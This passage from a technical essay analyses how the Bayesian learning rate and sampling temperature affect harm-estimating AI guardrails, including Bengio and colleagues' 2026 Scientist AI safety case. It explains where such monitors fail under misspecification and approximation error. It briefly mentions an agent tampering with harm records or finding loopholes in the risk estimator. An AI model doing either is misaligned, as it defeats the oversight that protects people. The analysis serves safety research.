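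The learning rate matters once the recording fails, because the failures count as evidence for the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the priors are equal and each unrecorded harm favors "recorded" by 99 to 1. With α = 0.01, the "occurred" hypothesis leaves the cautious set after two failures at η = 1 and after 11 at η = 0.1. Bengio and colleagues propose preventing the first failure. If tampering with the records is harmful under the "occurred" hypothesis, and that hypothesis is still in the cautious set, the guardrail can reject the tampering before it corrupts any evidence.

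### Choosing the rate when harms are rare

SafeBayes chooses η by the total log loss on all observations, so ordinary events can determine the η used for a question about rare ones. Suppose that actions cause harm once in 1,000 times and a hypothesis predicts harm once in 10,000. Over 10,000 actions, the harm labels count against this hypothesis by about 14 nats on average. If it predicts ordinary outcomes better than its rival by 0.1 nats per action, it gains 1,000 nats. The selected η will then mostly reflect how well the hypotheses predict ordinary outcomes.

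Scoring only the harm labels would test the relevant predictions but leave very little data. If harm occurs once in 100,000 actions, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 actions include no harm. A score based on these labels would then favor whichever learning rate gives the most weight to the safest hypotheses.

An analyst could also use separate learning rates for ordinary observations and harm labels, for example by tempering the ordinary observations and counting the labels in full. This would prevent a bad model of ordinary events from overwhelming the few informative labels. The proof would then require the product of the two tempered ratios to average at most 1 at every step, and the analyst would have to choose two rates.

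The calibration methods designed to give intervals their stated coverage assume independent observations, but an agent's actions depend on what it has already seen. In the bandit, each reward changed the agent's beliefs and therefore its next choice. Treating each episode as one unit helps only if the agent does not learn from one episode to the next. A guardrail also affects its own data, because nobody learns whether an action it rejected would have caused harm. The records therefore cover mostly actions that the guardrail rated safe.

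Choosing η from the same data that determine the posterior weakens the guarantee only if the procedure might pick a rate above the critical one. The inequality that relates $M_t(\eta)$ to $M_t(\bar\eta)$ holds simultaneously for all rates up to the critical one, so a procedure can move among these rates after seeing the data without weakening the guarantee. The failure probability is therefore at most δ plus the probability that the procedure ever picks a rate above the critical one.

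That chance can be large. For the same two coins, SafeBayes on average gives its best score to η = 1, which is far above the critical rate. A separate data set from before deployment would let the analyst fix the rate, or an upper limit on it, in advance. This would stop a misleading run of observations from raising the rate when caution matters most, but it would not show that the limit is below the critical rate. The critical rate also depends on the agent's environment, so a limit that was safe before deployment may become unsafe if the environment changes.

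### Learning rate and sampling temperature

A realistic harm estimator has too many hypotheses to list. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference, in which a neural network learns to propose hypotheses roughly in proportion to their posterior weight. They suggest sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature to find a cautious but plausible hypothesis.

Sampling at this temperature, $T$, changes the network's probability of proposing hypothesis $\theta$ from $q(\theta)$ to one proportional to $q(\theta)^{1/T}$. A low $T$ concentrates the search on the hypotheses with the highest $q(\theta)$, and a high $T$ spreads it out. But a high $T$ weakens the effects of the prior and of the network's errors as well as those of the data. The learning rate changes only the weight of the data in the posterior that the network is supposed to approximate, so this temperature is not its inverse.

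Suppose two hypotheses have equal priors and one has a log-likelihood 20 nats lower than the other. Its posterior weight is about two in a billion at η = 1 and 12% at η = 0.1. Samples from the standard posterior cannot reliably be reweighted to match η = 0.1, because a million draws would have only about a 0.2% chance of including the weaker hypothesis, and reweighting cannot restore a hypothesis that is missing from the sample. The network therefore has to learn the tempered posterior from the start.

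Raising the sampling temperature can help if the network samples a hypothesis too rarely, but not if the network gives it zero probability, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Training may leave a dangerous hypothesis with zero probability even if it has substantial weight in the exact posterior. The harm bound assumes an exact posterior, so it does not cover this error. Bengio and colleagues leave the correction for approximation errors as an open problem, and warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

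### The 2026 safety case for the Scientist AI

LawZero, the research organization behind the Scientist AI, expects the system to evaluate the actions of other AI systems and block those that may cause harm. In the July 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues analyze the system's Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability of natural-language statements. The network's target is the standard posterior, with η = 1.

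The safety case requires the model class to contain a correct causal model of the world. The supporting argument is that the class includes programs of any length, with a prior that gives exponentially less weight to longer ones. This makes it more plausible that the class contains the truth, but the truth may have very little prior weight. A 1,000-bit program might start with a weight of about $2^{-1000}$, or $10^{-301}$. The earlier harm bound would then require an even smaller α, which would let in a vast number of strange hypotheses.

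If the class does contain the truth, tempering slows learning. A correct program with a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$ needs a tempered log-likelihood advantage of about 693 nats to match the posterior weight of a simple but false program whose prior weight is close to 1. If the correct program gains 0.1 nats per observation before tempering, this takes about 7,000 observations at η = 1 and 70,000 at η = 0.1. Until then, a lower η leaves more weight on the simpler program, whether or not it predicts less harm.

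The Predictor can answer a query directly or average over possible explanations proposed by a second component, the Explainer. When the query involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim as a separate statement. If an inspector reports that nobody was hurt, the system would consider whether anybody was hurt, not just whether the inspector wrote the report. This rule guards against the Explainer omitting the relevant hypothesis, but it does not determine that hypothesis's probability when the data cannot distinguish a true report from a false one.

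The safety case also defines "epistemic caution", but measures it against the posterior instead of the truth. For a tolerance of 2%, the Predictor fails this test if it gives a probability below 1% while the posterior gives more than 2%, or makes the corresponding mistake near 100%. If misspecification has lowered the posterior to 0.1%, a Predictor that also gives 0.1% passes.

The proposed guardrail compares the log odds of harm when the system releases a prediction with the log odds when it withholds it, and blocks the release if the increase is too large. Giving more weight to a pessimistic hypothesis can therefore make the guardrail less cautious. Suppose one hypothesis puts the probability of harm at 1% if the prediction is released and 0.1% if it is withheld, while a pessimistic one puts it at 50% in both cases. The two have equal priors, but the pessimistic hypothesis has a log-likelihood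 14 nats lower. At η = 1 it has almost no weight, and releasing the prediction raises the log odds by 2.3. At η = 0.1 it has about 20% of the weight, so the average probabilities are 10.8% and 10.1%, and the log odds rise by only 0.08. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the prediction under standard Bayes but release it at η = 0.1.

Small increases can also add up. If each of 50 releases raises the log odds by 0.1, a harm probability of one in 10,000 grows to about 1.5%. The safety case therefore needs a separate assumption that the guardrail keeps the total increase, calculated with the exact posterior, acceptable over a whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have to check or assume this for each kind of harm and each deployment.

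The main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors combine to allow serious harm. It does not cover harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. For approximation errors, the safety case recommends conservative margins and withholding predictions when uncertainty is large. These margins do not protect against misspecification.
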